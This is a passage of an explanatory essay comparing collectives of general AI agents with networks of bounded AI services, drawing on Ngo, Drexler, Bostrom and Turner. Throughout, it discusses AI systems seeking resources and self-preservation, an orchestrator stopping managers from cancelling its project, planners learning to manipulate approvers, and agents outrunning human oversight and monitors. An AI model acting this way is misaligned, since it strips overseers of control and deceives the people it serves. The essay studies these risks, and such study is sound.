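# Do collectives of general AI agents carry different risks from systems of specialised AI services?

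## Three ways to combine AI systems, and how they differ

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI programs that divide up work, exchange messages and produce a joint result. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues point out in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that most research on the dangers of advanced AI has focused on a single powerful system. Groups raise a further problem because they can be made of different kinds of AI. Some combine narrow programs that each finish a limited task and stop. Others combine agents that could each do most of the work alone and that may have aims of their own. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo drew this contrast in *AGIs as collectives* (2020), where he listed three designs in which several entities work together. Whether the two kinds of group carry different risks is still an open question.

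### One job under each design

To develop a new drug, someone has to choose a biological target, design molecules that act on it, predict which of them are toxic, plan the trials, analyse the results and write the submission to the regulator.

In the first design, the company uses a single AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can handle most kinds of cognitive work) made up of modules. Its developers trained all the modules together for one objective, so each adapted to the others. One module might hold chemical knowledge and another might plan, but the division need not follow the steps of the drug programme. The modules may also communicate in a private code that emerged during training.

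In the second design, the company links many separate AI services. An AI service is an AI system that delivers a bounded result for a given task, using bounded resources in bounded time. This definition follows *AI Services (CAIS)*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong. One service predicts the shape of the target protein. AlphaFold, which *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) classes as superhuman in a single domain, could do this. Another service receives a list of molecules, returns a toxicity score for each and stops. An orchestrator divides the large task, assigns the parts to services and combines the results. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Eric Drexler, 2019) treats such coordination as one more service. Drexler proposed networks of this kind as a safer way to get what people want from an AGI.

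Tomašev and colleagues give an example from finance. An orchestrating agent has a second agent search for market news and company filings. A third agent extracts revenue and net income from the filings, a fourth runs code on the figures to find trends, and the orchestrator writes the summary. Together, the four agents can produce a financial analysis that none of them can produce alone.

The third design is what Ngo calls a collective AGI, which is many generally intelligent agents working together, considered as one system. Here the drug company might run several thousand agents, any of which could in principle take on any step. They would organise themselves much as a human research department does. An agent could design molecules in the morning and criticise the trial plan in the afternoon, and one that found a bad toxicity result could propose dropping the target. Ngo expected such systems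 to arise either from training many agents in a shared environment from the start or from training one AGI and copying it. Developers might copy an AGI because more copies can do more work, and copies that communicate can share what they learn.

Ngo first wrote "population AGI" and changed the term to match the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. A *collective superintelligence* is a large number of smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, people can improve such a system by adding intellects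 or organising them better, and it does best on tasks that split into parts for parallel work. Agents could screen a million molecules in parallel, for instance, but no number of agents could run two stages of a trial in parallel if the second depends on the results of the first.

Bostrom's definition sets a minimum performance for the whole system but doesn't specify what the smaller intellects can do by themselves or what they want, so a large enough network of services might meet it. Ngo's collective AGI is narrower, since every member has to be generally intelligent.

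### Ngo's four differences

Ngo lists four ways in which a collective AGI differs from the other designs. The first is how it is trained, which distinguishes it only from the AGI made of modules. Developers train modules centrally on a single objective. In a collective, training shapes each member's behaviour individually, and cooperation appears, during training or later in use, because it suits the members' own incentives. For example, the molecule designer shares its results with the trial planner because it has benefited from sharing.

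Members of a collective are also fairly alike, since they aren't trained on wholly different tasks and may even start out identical. In 2020, Ngo described services as systems trained separately on different tasks.

That second contrast holds less well now, because developers build many AI products on a foundation model, a model trained once on broad data and then adapted or prompted for many tasks. The toxicity service and the trial-planning service may therefore be the same foundation model with different instructions. Genewein and colleagues describe specialisation in today's AI collectives as often superficial, produced by prompting a generalist model or by generalist agents dividing roles among themselves, and they attribute much of the efficiency gain to parallel work. A system can therefore be organised like a service network but made up of general agents, as a collective is.

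The third difference is that every member is generally intelligent. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* focuses on how a system acquires its abilities. It distinguishes systems that do well at many tasks because developers optimised them for each one from agents that can grasp new tasks with little or no such preparation. Both accounts allow for degrees of generality. In a group, a generally intelligent member can take on several roles and deal with other members in ways that no designer specified. For example, a toxicity scorer has one kind of output, but a general agent assigned to score toxicity could also write to the regulator.

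The last difference is the scale of goals. Ngo writes that each member of a collective AGI might have arbitrarily large-scale goals of its own. An agent with a large-scale goal weighs effects far away in space and time and does not confine itself to the usual context of the task. "Return toxicity scores for these molecules" is a small goal, while "rid the world of this disease" and "make this company dominate the market for decades" are large ones. Drexler (2019), in a set of workshop slides titled *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, draws a similar contrast: the default goals are resources and autonomy in models of AGI agents, and completing the task in models of AI services.

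Resources and autonomy are standard examples of instrumental goals, which are goals pursued because they help achieve another goal. An agent trying to end a disease can use money, computing power and its own continued operation, whether or not it values them for their own sake. This is more worrying if the agent's actual goal differs from the one people assigned to it. An AI system is aligned if its goals and behaviour match what the people responsible for it intend. The research that tries to achieve this is also called alignment.

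Members of a collective AGI are generally intelligent by definition, but Ngo's fourth difference is only that they "might" have large-scale goals. A system can have either trait without the other. Drexler's standard example is machine translation, where knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology would improve the output, but the task is still to turn one text into another. A developer could also, in principle, give a narrow scheduling program an objective with no end date. Someone who claims that collectives are more dangerous than services could therefore be concerned about the members' abilities, their goals, or the combination, and the remedies would differ. A developer who fears the goals can assign shorter and smaller tasks, but that helps much less if the danger comes from the members' abilities.

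The last two differences, in members' abilities and goals, therefore matter most when comparing collectives with services. How the members are trained and how alike they are also matter, because identical members may share identical faults and large-scale goals would presumably come from training. But both describe a member's origins, and its abilities and goals more directly determine what it could do to people and what reason it would have to do it.

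Tomašev and colleagues describe a kind of system that the list of three does not quite cover. Their "patchwork AGI" is a network of agents with complementary skills that together can do what an AGI could do, though none is an AGI by itself. The agents are more flexible than Drexler's services, since they may pass work to one another, buy skills they lack in a market, and manage without a central orchestrator. But they are less general than Ngo requires. Tomašev and colleagues add that the agents may be copies of one base model, which again mixes features that Ngo had kept apart. Such a network could also form without anyone deciding to build it, and might go unrecognised for a while.

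### What Ngo compared, and the chimpanzee's view

After setting out the three designs, Ngo left services aside and compared a collective AGI with a single AGI that could do the same amount of high-level intellectual work. He found considerations on both sides. Members of a collective have to communicate in a standard language, which might make the system easier for humans to inspect, especially if the designers limit how much the members can send. A collective can also redesign its own rules of cooperation, while the modules of a single AGI fit together more rigidly and probably more efficiently. Retraining a collective towards new goals looks harder than retraining a single AGI. When thousands of agents contribute to one result, it is hard to tell which agent's behaviour deserves credit, and an agent that starts to learn a new skill may disrupt the others and so receive less reward.

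Ngo was unsure, but thought a collective would probably be less goal-directed than an equally intelligent single AGI, because its members may pursue different goals. He acknowledged, however, that competition among them could push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour. Overall, he thought the choice between a collective and a single AGI depends mainly on how developers train the collective's individual members. If both were trained the same way, he found it much less clear which to prefer. The essay's terms can also be used to compare collectives with AI services, but the essay does not make that comparison.

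Ngo explains why groups of agents are a concern by considering humans from the standpoint of chimpanzees. No single human was intelligent enough to take over the world, but millions of humans went through cultural evolution, which made the human collective far more intelligent than any of its members. On this view, a developer who tests one agent and finds it no cleverer than a person can't conclude that it is harmless, because a group of such agents could be far more intelligent than any one of them.

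The analogy shows that a group can be dangerous even when its individual members are not. It is less useful for comparing collectives with services, because every human is generally intelligent. Human history has no example of a civilisation of narrow specialists, each unable to do anything outside their trade, competing with chimpanzees.

### Where one AI ends and the next begins

All of this assumes that one can tell a single AI from several. In a comment on Ngo's essay, Donald Hobson doubted that this boundary marks a real division in the world. He accepted that some cases are clearly one AI and others clearly a population, but expected many cases in between, like the icy lumps that may or may not count as planets.

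One of his examples is iterated distillation and amplification, a proposed training method. A person works on hard problems with the help of many copies of a model, developers train a new model to imitate the person and the copies working together, and the process repeats with the new model. The result is a single system, perhaps one neural network, but if the imitation is perfect, it does the work of an exponentially large group of people consulting one another.

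Copies are a more ordinary case in which it is unclear how many AIs there are. Hobson imagines agents that each consist of a neural network and a memory, and lists nine degrees of kinship between them, from bit-for-bit identical agents to agents with different architectures. Partway along are agents with the same network but no shared memory. If two such copies work on the drug programme and only one has the record of a failed trial, there is one AI if we count networks but two if we count memories. Genewein and colleagues note that similar AI instances can exchange stored experience and even the raw signals they learn from, so the count can also change over time.

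Hobson offered two ways to define "several AIs" more precisely. The first is to count AIs as separate if they have different final goals, so that game theory reasonably describes how they interact, as when one program randomises its actions to stop another from predicting them. The second is to imagine cutting every cable between two sets of computers and ask whether both sides would still behave as though they were pursuing a goal. In the drug programme, half of a collective AGI would presumably carry on developing the drug after the cut, while a toxicity scorer would wait for the next list of molecules.

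The two tests can disagree. For example, thousands of copies with one shared goal pass the cable test but fail the game-theoretic one. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by defining superintelligence in a way that doesn't require counting agents. They allow one superintelligence to consist of millions of instances, and they set the threshold above the performance of large groups of human experts.

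Hobson's objection seriously weakens any argument that depends on the number of AIs. It affects the third and fourth differences less, because we can assess what any unit that acts on its own memory can do, and what goal it is pursuing, without deciding whether a copy on another server is a separate being. The objection matters most for claims about the group, because if all the members are copies with the same goal, a goal that describes the group's behaviour may just be the goal each copy already has.

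Three questions remain unsettled. Does a member with a large-scale goal have reason to do harmful things that a member with a bounded task has no reason to do? If every member's goal is small, does general ability in each member still add to the danger? And can a group pursue a goal that nobody assigned to any of its members, so that the group is unsafe even if people check every member and find nothing wrong?

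## The argument that bounded services are safer

In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. Later writers on AI risk often imagined this process centred on a single agent that rewrites itself, becomes superintelligent and then pursues goals in the world. Drexler agreed that AI could improve very fast, but thought it could do so without any such agent. His alternative, *comprehensive AI services* or CAIS, is a pool of services that can together perform any task, including creating new services. He offered CAIS both as a description of how AI was already developing and as advice on how to keep AI safe.

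### Tasks that end

A translation service's task ends once it has translated a sentence. More money or computing power wouldn't help with the task after that, so the service has no reason to seek them. Drexler didn't think greater intelligence would change this. He relied on Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The thesis implies that a highly intelligent system could have a goal as limited as translating a sentence, although it is more familiar as a warning that such a system could have a terrible goal.

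Drexler also argued that stronger optimisation doesn't always make an AI system more dangerous. A car optimised for racing can't carry a busload of passengers. Similarly, developers can reward a toxicity scorer for accuracy and penalise it for the computing it uses. Planning a takeover would use computing without making the scores more accurate, so training would tend to remove any capacity for it. Developers can set the penalty above the real price of computing to make the system narrower.

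Drexler says this works only if the objective has limits in space, time and scope, and penalises resource use and unintended effects on people. If the objective is to raise a company's share price indefinitely, better optimisation makes matters worse. Developers also need to know which side effects people would mind. Drexler hoped that models trained on large collections of text and video could predict this.

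A service can also stay fixed after its release. Drexler imagines a brilliant expert who loses the ability to form long-term memories. We would still call the expert intelligent, even though they had stopped learning. AI developers routinely separate learning from performance. They can collect experience from a million copies in use, train a new version centrally, and test it before release, so that people use the same version that the developers tested. Yet a fixed system may still gain new abilities without being retrained, for example by reading a genetics textbook and saving notes to a file.

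### Parts that disagree

Even if each service is harmless, the whole network might act like one powerful agent. Discussions of this worry often draw on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices are consistent in certain ways, it acts as though it gave every possible outcome *o* a number *u(o)*, called its utility, and chose the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

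Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *u(o)*

Here P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given the action, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Drexler replied that the theorem's conditions are easy to meet. An agent that acts only once can't contradict itself, so it meets them trivially. A toxicity scorer could meet them with a utility function that depends only on the accuracy of the current score.

Consistency in the individual agents also doesn't carry over to the system they form. There is no standard way to add up the utilities of different agents, and game theory shows that rational agents can reach an outcome even when another would have been better for some of them and worse for none. Drexler saw conflict between agents as useful. A drug company could reward one service for proposing molecules and another for finding faults in the proposals. It could also ask one service a question and have a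 competing service check the answer, which it couldn't do if the two were really a single agent. He thought this diversity would also make collusion difficult.

This shows that a system of rational parts doesn't have to behave like one rational agent, but it still could. Suppose the drug company trains all its services together, adjusting each one based on errors in the final result. The molecule designer and its critic then share an objective, and the network begins to resemble the single AGI made of modules. Drexler's argument is strongest for services that developers train separately and reward for different things.

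### Automating AI research

If AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate AI research, since that consists of human tasks. Drexler's examples of these research tasks include inventing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of them requires an agent that can do everything, and by 2017 researchers were already using AI to search for better network designs. Each improvement can speed up the next, so AI technology can keep advancing without any system rewriting itself.

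Drexler also argues that an AI agent would have to be very good at AI development before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. Its developers would therefore have that ability available before the danger arrived, and could use it to speed up ordinary research instead. They could also keep control without slowing the work, because people can set research goals and monitor results without approving every step. A new training method has no direct effect on the outside world until someone uses it in an application, and Drexler expects people to be closely involved at that stage.

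The argument shows that developers could take the safer route, but whether they would take it depends on what they and their customers want.

### Who would want a general agent?

Drexler argued that services could supply all the particular things people want from AI, such as a new drug, a proof or a safe drive home, and that when a new need arose, other services could develop a system to meet it. He concluded that a general agent would add little. He also thought it would be harder to build, because a single system would have to be able to do everything the services could do together, including AI research. In his view, the term "self-improvement" obscured this work, which would still have to be done.

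Foundation models such as large language models have weakened this part of the case, because one model can provide many services that Drexler had expected would require separate systems. By 2023, he accepted that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought and that people would probably build them. He still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be safer or more valuable than an equally capable system of task-focused agents.

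A general agent could still be more valuable to some buyers. A network of services can produce whatever the economy needs, but someone who simply wants more money isn't asking for a bounded result, and may prefer an agent that pursues money by any available route with almost no supervision. The claim that services meet most demand for general ability therefore seems right for most products but wrong for at least one common goal, making money.

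### Dangers that services leave in place

As an example of the dangers of open-ended money-making, Drexler imagined someone giving an AI system access to the internet and other AI services, and training it by trial and reward to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. The system could bet that a company's shares will fall, then bring the price down by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. Drexler thought people might well build agents like this, and that they posed particularly difficult problems.

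Powerful services would also help people who mean harm. A comprehensive set of services can build an unsafe agent on request, and Drexler thought general agents would probably appear unless someone actively prevented it. Other services could harm the people who enjoy them, as addictive games do. Competition might favour such services, since an appealing product can win customers even if it is bad for them.

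Drexler also warned that linked services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and he saw no sharp line between agents and non-agents. He expected something like instrumental goals to appear across the economy, because useful AI systems stay in operation, their owners protect them from tampering, and competition drives improvements and brings in resources. The economy therefore tends to gain resources and better technology, even if no system in it has planned this. Drexler called these tendencies tropisms, after the way plants grow towards light, and denied that they amounted to a will.

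He argued mainly that services give people more places to intervene. Developers can test a component before reusing it, restrict the information it receives and have independent services check its work. They can also monitor which services a system uses. A system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food. If it started using one that synthesises neurotoxins, a monitor could raise an alarm without understanding the system's internal workings.

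### Can people divide the work?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo was broadly sympathetic to Drexler's prediction that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single AI could do nearly all of them at a superhuman level. For example, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding the law as they do.

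But Ngo argued that powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent, a single system with all the abilities. In the drug programme, a service that only returns toxicity scores is fairly easy to check, but the company needs many such services and some way to fit them together. A service that runs the whole clinical trial saves much of that effort, but it has to deal with patients, budgets, regulators and surprises, so it needs much of what makes a general agent worrying.

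Ngo doubted that weak services could compete, mainly because many tasks don't divide cleanly. His example was the essay he was writing. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise that impression as he wrote and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He objected to the requirement that people specify, or at least understand, what each module does and how it communicates with the others, but not to modules themselves. Without that requirement, however, the word "service" loses its meaning, because we could call each lobe of a human brain a service without making the person any safer.

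He also pointed to the success of *end-to-end training*, in which developers train one system to get from the input to the final result without specifying the intermediate steps. Such systems were already outperforming ones that people had designed piece by piece. And since humans use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks, many services would probably need similar faculties, so merging them would be efficient. Ngo thought that a merged system that could also learn new tasks quickly, without retraining for each one, would be the kind of AGI that people usually worry about.

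Drexler has a good reply to the point about end-to-end training. Such training needs a measure of success, and it is hard to say what single measure would teach a general system tasks as unrelated as witty conversation and skilful driving. Separate components can also make a system more reliable in unfamiliar situations. Children rarely chase balls into the road, so a car trained only on roads may be unprepared when one does. A component trained on human behaviour in general will have seen children chase balls in playgrounds.

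Drexler adds that components can be distinct and still closely integrated, for instance by exchanging learned codes instead of plain language. That might resolve Ngo's doubts about performance, but it would make the system somewhat less safe, because the more freely services exchange information in codes that people can't read, the harder it is to know what each one has learned or to notice that something is wrong.

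The balance may also shift as data and computing power grow. When they are scarce relative to the difficulty of a task, a system that people have divided into parts tends to do better. With more of both, a single trained system can overtake it, and developers then use the divided approach for harder tasks. The spread of foundation models fits Ngo's prediction that developers would merge shared faculties, although many products still confine those models to bounded tasks. I expect the divided approach to last longest where people value reliability or inspection enough to give up some performance.

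### The orchestrator problem

A network of services also needs an orchestrator. Ngo thought that an orchestrator able to combine services for any new task would need a broad understanding of the world. If combinations of services can do most complex tasks, an orchestrator with a goal of its own could pursue it by instructing the other services, even if each of them was safe on its own.

Ngo was also concerned about the length of the orchestrator's task. Developers often train AI systems in *episodes*, stretches of activity over which they measure success. An episode for a translation service may last one sentence. An orchestrator that has to carry out and monitor complex plans may need episodes of any length, which would put an open-ended planner at the centre of a system of bounded services. If developers reward the drug programme's orchestrator only when a regulator approves the drug years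 later, training favours anything that makes approval more likely. That could include securing a larger budget or stopping managers from cancelling the project.

Drexler would divide the orchestrator too. Finding out what users want, choosing services, supplying them with resources and checking their work are all bounded tasks. His most detailed example is a system for engineering design. One component talks to the customer and produces an informal description of the product. Another turns that description into technical requirements. Others generate possible designs, simulate them and score them against the requirements, and a shared library stores designs for reuse. The system plans extensively, but no component has the job of bringing about a particular state of the world.

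Drexler applied the same reasoning to medicine. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares had described a superintelligent system that, when told to cure cancer, might steal resources, fill the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler found it hard to imagine that developers would train one system to treat cancer research as a single task. Research managers, reviewers, regulators, physicians and patients make separate decisions, and the law often requires human oversight of them. AI services could help with each decision while leaving it to the people who make it now. Checking the work would take time, so a cure might arrive later than it would from an unsupervised agent.

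Ngo had anticipated this reply. He wrote that if the orchestrator is itself a collection of services, the real disagreement is about how well such a collection can compete. The orchestrator problem is then a question of whether people can divide the work without losing too much performance.

A further difficulty became clear when readers of Drexler's report debated a simple case online. One service spends an hour producing a plan for some long-term task, and a second carries out the plan's next step. Both do bounded work, but together they might be able to do almost anything. The pair seems at first to have no instrumental goals, because neither service gains anything by staying in operation after its turn.

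But limiting planning to an hour doesn't limit what the plan covers. A plan to cure cancer within ten years might call for acquiring money, gaining influence or deceiving officials who could stop the work. The second service would pursue these instrumental goals by carrying out the plan one step at a time, without having any long-term goal of its own. So bounded services can together form a general system that acts on instrumental goals.

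The division still helps, because people can inspect the plan as it passes from one service to the other. They can reject it or ask a second planner to criticise it. A unified agent may never produce a plan in a form that anyone can read. This protection disappears if someone connects the two services directly to save time, or trains the planner to write plans that only a machine can follow. In this example, the time limits do little for safety without the inspection.

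Even when people inspect plans, a planner might learn to write plans that they approve for bad reasons. Drexler proposed changing what developers reward. Suppose a plan is worth *v* if the client follows it and nothing otherwise, and the client follows it with probability *q*. A planner rewarded for results does best by maximising *q* × *v*. An honest plan worth 10 with a 50% chance of acceptance has an expected value of 5. A worse plan, worth 8 but presented so cleverly that the client accepts it 90% of the time, has an expected value of 7.2, so the planner learns to manipulate. If developers reward only *v*, the honest plan scores 10 and the worse plan scores 8, and persuasion does not affect the reward. Drexler admitted that competition might still favour manipulative advisers, because developers who want customers have a reason to reward *q*.

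### Keeping people in charge

Ngo also doubted that people would remain part of the process. If a chief executive can't improve on the strategy one AI proposes or the way another carries it out, the company has little reason to keep one. It could join its narrow systems into a single system that makes decisions and acts on them, with a goal such as "maximise shareholder value". That goal has no end date and could justify almost any profitable action. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

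They disagreed about how strong the pressure would be. Drexler accepted that people would hand over decisions where speed matters, as in missile defence or high-frequency trading. Strategy moves more slowly, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. A leader could choose among them quickly, even by instinct, and approve the system's emergency responses in advance. Drexler also expected senior decision makers to keep their authority.

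People would probably keep the authority to choose between plans, but that wouldn't necessarily give them control. A chief executive who picks by instinct from a list of plans they can't evaluate is more like a board of directors, which can dismiss the person running the company but doesn't run it. That power is useful, but it protects the company much better against an obviously bad plan than against a persuasive one. A rival that skips the review may also gain an advantage. How much this matters depends on how long a serious review takes compared with the rest of the work, which neither Drexler nor Ngo tried to measure.

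### If unified agents come later

Despite these objections, Ngo thought that if both kinds of superintelligence existed, the one made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He guessed that Drexler would agree. But he expected that people would eventually build unified agents with unbounded goals, and that those agents would overtake the services because they would have a more efficient internal structure and would work harder at improving themselves. He didn't want to rely on global coordination to prevent this, since humans are generally bad at it.

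Part of the disagreement is about whether human evolution or engineering is the better guide to how AI will develop. Humans are the only general intelligence we know, and they are individuals who pursue open-ended goals. Ngo took this as a reason to expect something similar from AI, especially if AI progress comes from large-scale trial and error, as human intelligence did. Drexler thought the comparison misleading. An animal has to survive, act for itself and learn from its own experience, while engineers can build a system for one purpose, train it on the experience of many others and run it only when they need it. Engineering seems the better guide to what developers can build, but it is less helpful for predicting what they will end up with if they train agents in open-ended environments and keep whatever works.

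Ngo concluded, with less confidence than in his other claims, that technical researchers should concentrate on unified agents even if services came first. He gave a hypothetical example in which cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths removes only 4.5. The comparison could go the other way if research on services were much easier or if far fewer people had attempted it. Ngo still thought researchers should investigate how systems of bounded parts might be safer or more dangerous than the alternatives.

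Drexler responded to the prediction that unified agents would take over by arguing that, if powerful services come first, people can use them to prepare. They could build security systems with far more computing power, information and equipment than any new agent, so that people would already be able to contain it when it appeared.

This requires powerful services to arrive long enough before powerful agents. In 2019, Drexler expected a gap because he thought general agents would need conceptual breakthroughs that services would not. But if someone can make a capable agent by connecting a planner to a service that carries out its plans and giving both access to the internet, there may be very little time to prepare. Drexler's later view that language models make general agents easier to build suggests an even shorter gap, and so less time in which the relative safety of services could protect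 anyone.

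## How the scale of an agent's goal changes what it has reason to do

Drexler's services have no use for extra resources once a task is done, but agents with larger goals might still have a use for them. The best-known argument that advanced AI will seek power is about agents with large goals, though people often state it as if it applied to every intelligent system.

Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that certain instrumental goals would help an agent achieve its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many different intelligent agents will probably pursue them. In "Goals and Agency", a chapter of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo lists self-preservation, gaining resources, developing technology and self-improvement. An agent could come into conflict with people over these things just because controlling more would help it achieve its goal,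 even if it didn't hate anyone or enjoy power.

Ngo thought the instrumental convergence thesis implies dangerous behaviour only if an agent's final goal is large enough to benefit from the instrumental goals, and the agent identifies those goals and keeps pursuing them even when that leads to extreme outcomes. In 2020 he didn't think it was clear that AGIs would meet these conditions. It seems natural to expect them to, since people save money and can imagine being better at it. But evolution also gave humans a direct drive for power, so it is hard to tell how much of their behaviour comes from reasoning about what power is useful for. Humans took over the world through many individuals each inventing a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further afield, without anyone planning over centuries.

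AI systems could also gain power in ways the thesis doesn't cover. They might value power for its own sake, or people might give it to them.

### When gaining resources pays

Suppose an agent makes one unit of some product at each step. It could instead spend its first 10 steps gaining resources that double its rate. Over *T* steps, it makes *T* units if it starts work at once and 2(*T* − 10) units if it gains resources first. Gaining resources pays if

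2(*T* − 10) > *T*, which means *T* > 20.

An agent whose goal covers the next 15 steps makes 15 units if it starts at once and 10 if it gains resources first. With the same abilities and options, an agent whose goal covers the next 1,000 steps makes 1,000 units if it starts at once and 1,980 if it gains resources first.

If the agent's target is instead 12 units, it finishes at step 12 by starting production at once. Gaining resources first would take 10 steps and cut production to 6 steps, so the agent would finish later, at step 16.

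A target of 1,000 units is also bounded, but gaining resources cuts the time needed to reach it from 1,000 steps to 510. So a limit on the result removes the reason to gain resources only if the task is short compared with the time it takes to gain them. Once the agent has made its 1,000 units, it has no further use for the resources, whereas an agent that wants to make as many units as possible, for ever, will always have a use for them.

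An agent may also care less about what happens later. Suppose it multiplies the value of a unit by *γ* for each step it has to wait. Over an unlimited future, gaining resources first is better only if 2*γ*¹⁰ > 1, which requires *γ* to be above about 0.933. If each step's output counts for 10% less than the one before (*γ* = 0.9), the agent should start work at once, even though its goal has no end date.

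The AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) made a similar point in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, noting that a player who cares most about winning a particular timed chess game shouldn't spend the time building up resources to invest in better chess. She added that people often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years, so there may be limited economic demand for AI with very long-term goals. This is only partly reassuring, because money and influence can be useful within a few years.

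### The trouble with small goals

Even an agent with a small goal can have reason to acquire extra resources if they make success more likely. For example, an AI system that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, might turn the whole planet into computers to help it find the proof. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) traces this well-known example to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. A reader commenting on Ngo's chapter raised this case and asked whether even systems with very modest goals would have reason to seek influence.

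An agent with the target of 12 units can also have reason to gain resources first. Suppose it has a 95% chance of making the units if it starts at once, and a 99% chance if it gains resources first, because it then has spare equipment. If it cares only about whether the units get made, it should gain the resources and accept the delay.

A penalty on time can remove an agent's reason to seek more resources. Without one, even an agent with a 99.9% chance of success has a reason to seek more. If success is worth *v* and each step carries a penalty of *c*, then gaining resources that add 0.04*v* in expected value but take four extra steps brings a penalty of 4*c*. This is worthwhile only if *v* is more than 100 times *c*. This is why Drexler wanted to penalise services for the resources they use, but the penalty has to be large enough compared with the value of the task.

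Ngo replied that the example skips over what it means to give an AI a goal. Suppose developers reward a system whenever it solves a maths problem, and during training it can only think about the problems and cannot seize computers. It might learn the goal of solving them by any means possible, or of solving them by thinking. He would call only the first goal large-scale.

Ngo said that if he wanted to put a cup on a table and found that he would have to bring about world peace first, he would forget about the cup rather than adopt world peace as an instrumental goal. Similarly, someone who wants a coffee could order ten in case some don't arrive, but most people don't think of their aim as maximising the probability of getting coffee. He thought this was because concepts come with a context, and people notice when they have left it. He didn't think this depended on having safe values.

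The reader wondered whether this assumed that the AI had common sense, and so was already aligned. Ngo thought common sense might be hard to avoid, since a system trained to follow instructions does well only if it understands what people mean. That is a good reason to expect AI systems to understand the usual context of a task, but a weaker reason to expect them to stay within it, because a system can understand that nobody wanted ten coffees and still order them.

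Ngo also conceded that "large-scale" might be a bad name for the property he meant, since that property depends partly on how the agent thinks about its goal. He suggested that a large-scale goal carries a mental tag to ignore the context. For tasks such as managing a particular factory, he thought a goal that stays within reasonable boundaries was more natural, but he was unsure which kind of goal training would produce by default.

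This makes the scale of a goal harder to control. A developer can assign the task "prove this theorem" without knowing whether the agent has learned a small goal or a large one, because the same words describe both.

### Ngo's six traits

Another reader accepted the distinction but thought it was about agency rather than goals. Two AIs may have the same goal of proving the Riemann hypothesis, but one that converts the galaxy into a supercomputer to do it considers larger and more varied plans than one that just thinks about the problem. Ngo's account of *goal-directed agency* does include scale as one of its six traits.

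| Trait | A system with a lot of it | A system with little of it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | A physics model whose detailed picture of the world leaves out the model itself |
| Planning | Considers a wide range of plans, including long ones | A question-answering system that only considers how to split up the question |
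| Consequentialism | Judges plans by the value of their outcomes | A system that mainly follows rules about how to act |
| Scale | Takes account of effects over large distances and long periods | An agent that ignores the long-term effects of what it does |
| Coherence | Works as a whole towards the plan it judges best | A person whose impulses conflict with their considered aims |
| Flexibility | Adapts its plan as circumstances change | An agent that can carry out a plan made by others but can't rethink it well |

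Each trait comes in degrees, and Ngo offered the list as a starting point, not a complete definition. A calculator probably has none of the traits. A satellite navigation system has a little consequentialism, because it changes its route to avoid traffic. AGI as traditionally pictured has all six, which would allow it to seek power for instrumental reasons. The content of its goal still matters, since a highly agentic AI that wanted to remain subordinate to humans might never seek influence.

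Ngo thought developers would have to train for these traits, which wouldn't appear just because a system became more intelligent. He could imagine a language model that answered questions no human could answer but had none of these traits. Yet a complex environment rewards agents that think further ahead, and competition rewards those that plan over a longer period than their rivals. If he is right, training many agents together, as the developers of a collective AGI might do, is more likely to produce members with large-scale goals than training services separately on short tasks. Ngo noted that the overall effect of interactions between agents is hard to predict, since in humans they also led to altruism.

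### A theorem about power

The instrumental convergence thesis is an informal argument, but Turner and colleagues proved a version of it for a simplified mathematical setting called a *Markov decision process*. It has finitely many states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for which state follows each action. A reward function *R* assigns a number to every state. A policy specifies an action for each state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible, where each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by *γ*.

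They defined the power of a state *s* as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a range of possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E[*V\**(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V\** is the most reward the agent can earn starting from *s*. The formula subtracts the reward for *s* itself because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent stuck for ever in a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

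The main theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future. Let *D* and *D′* be two sets of long-run patterns of behaviour that the agent could settle into, such as staying in one state for ever. If *D* contains a copy of *D′*, meaning that some swap of states turns *D′* into part of *D*, then for most reward functions

P(the best pattern is in *D*) ≥ P(the best pattern is in *D′*).

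The theorem also requires that *D* and *D′* together share no states with the other patterns that could be best. "Most" here means that shuffling any reward function's numbers among the states in every possible way produces at least as many functions that favour *D* as favour *D′*.

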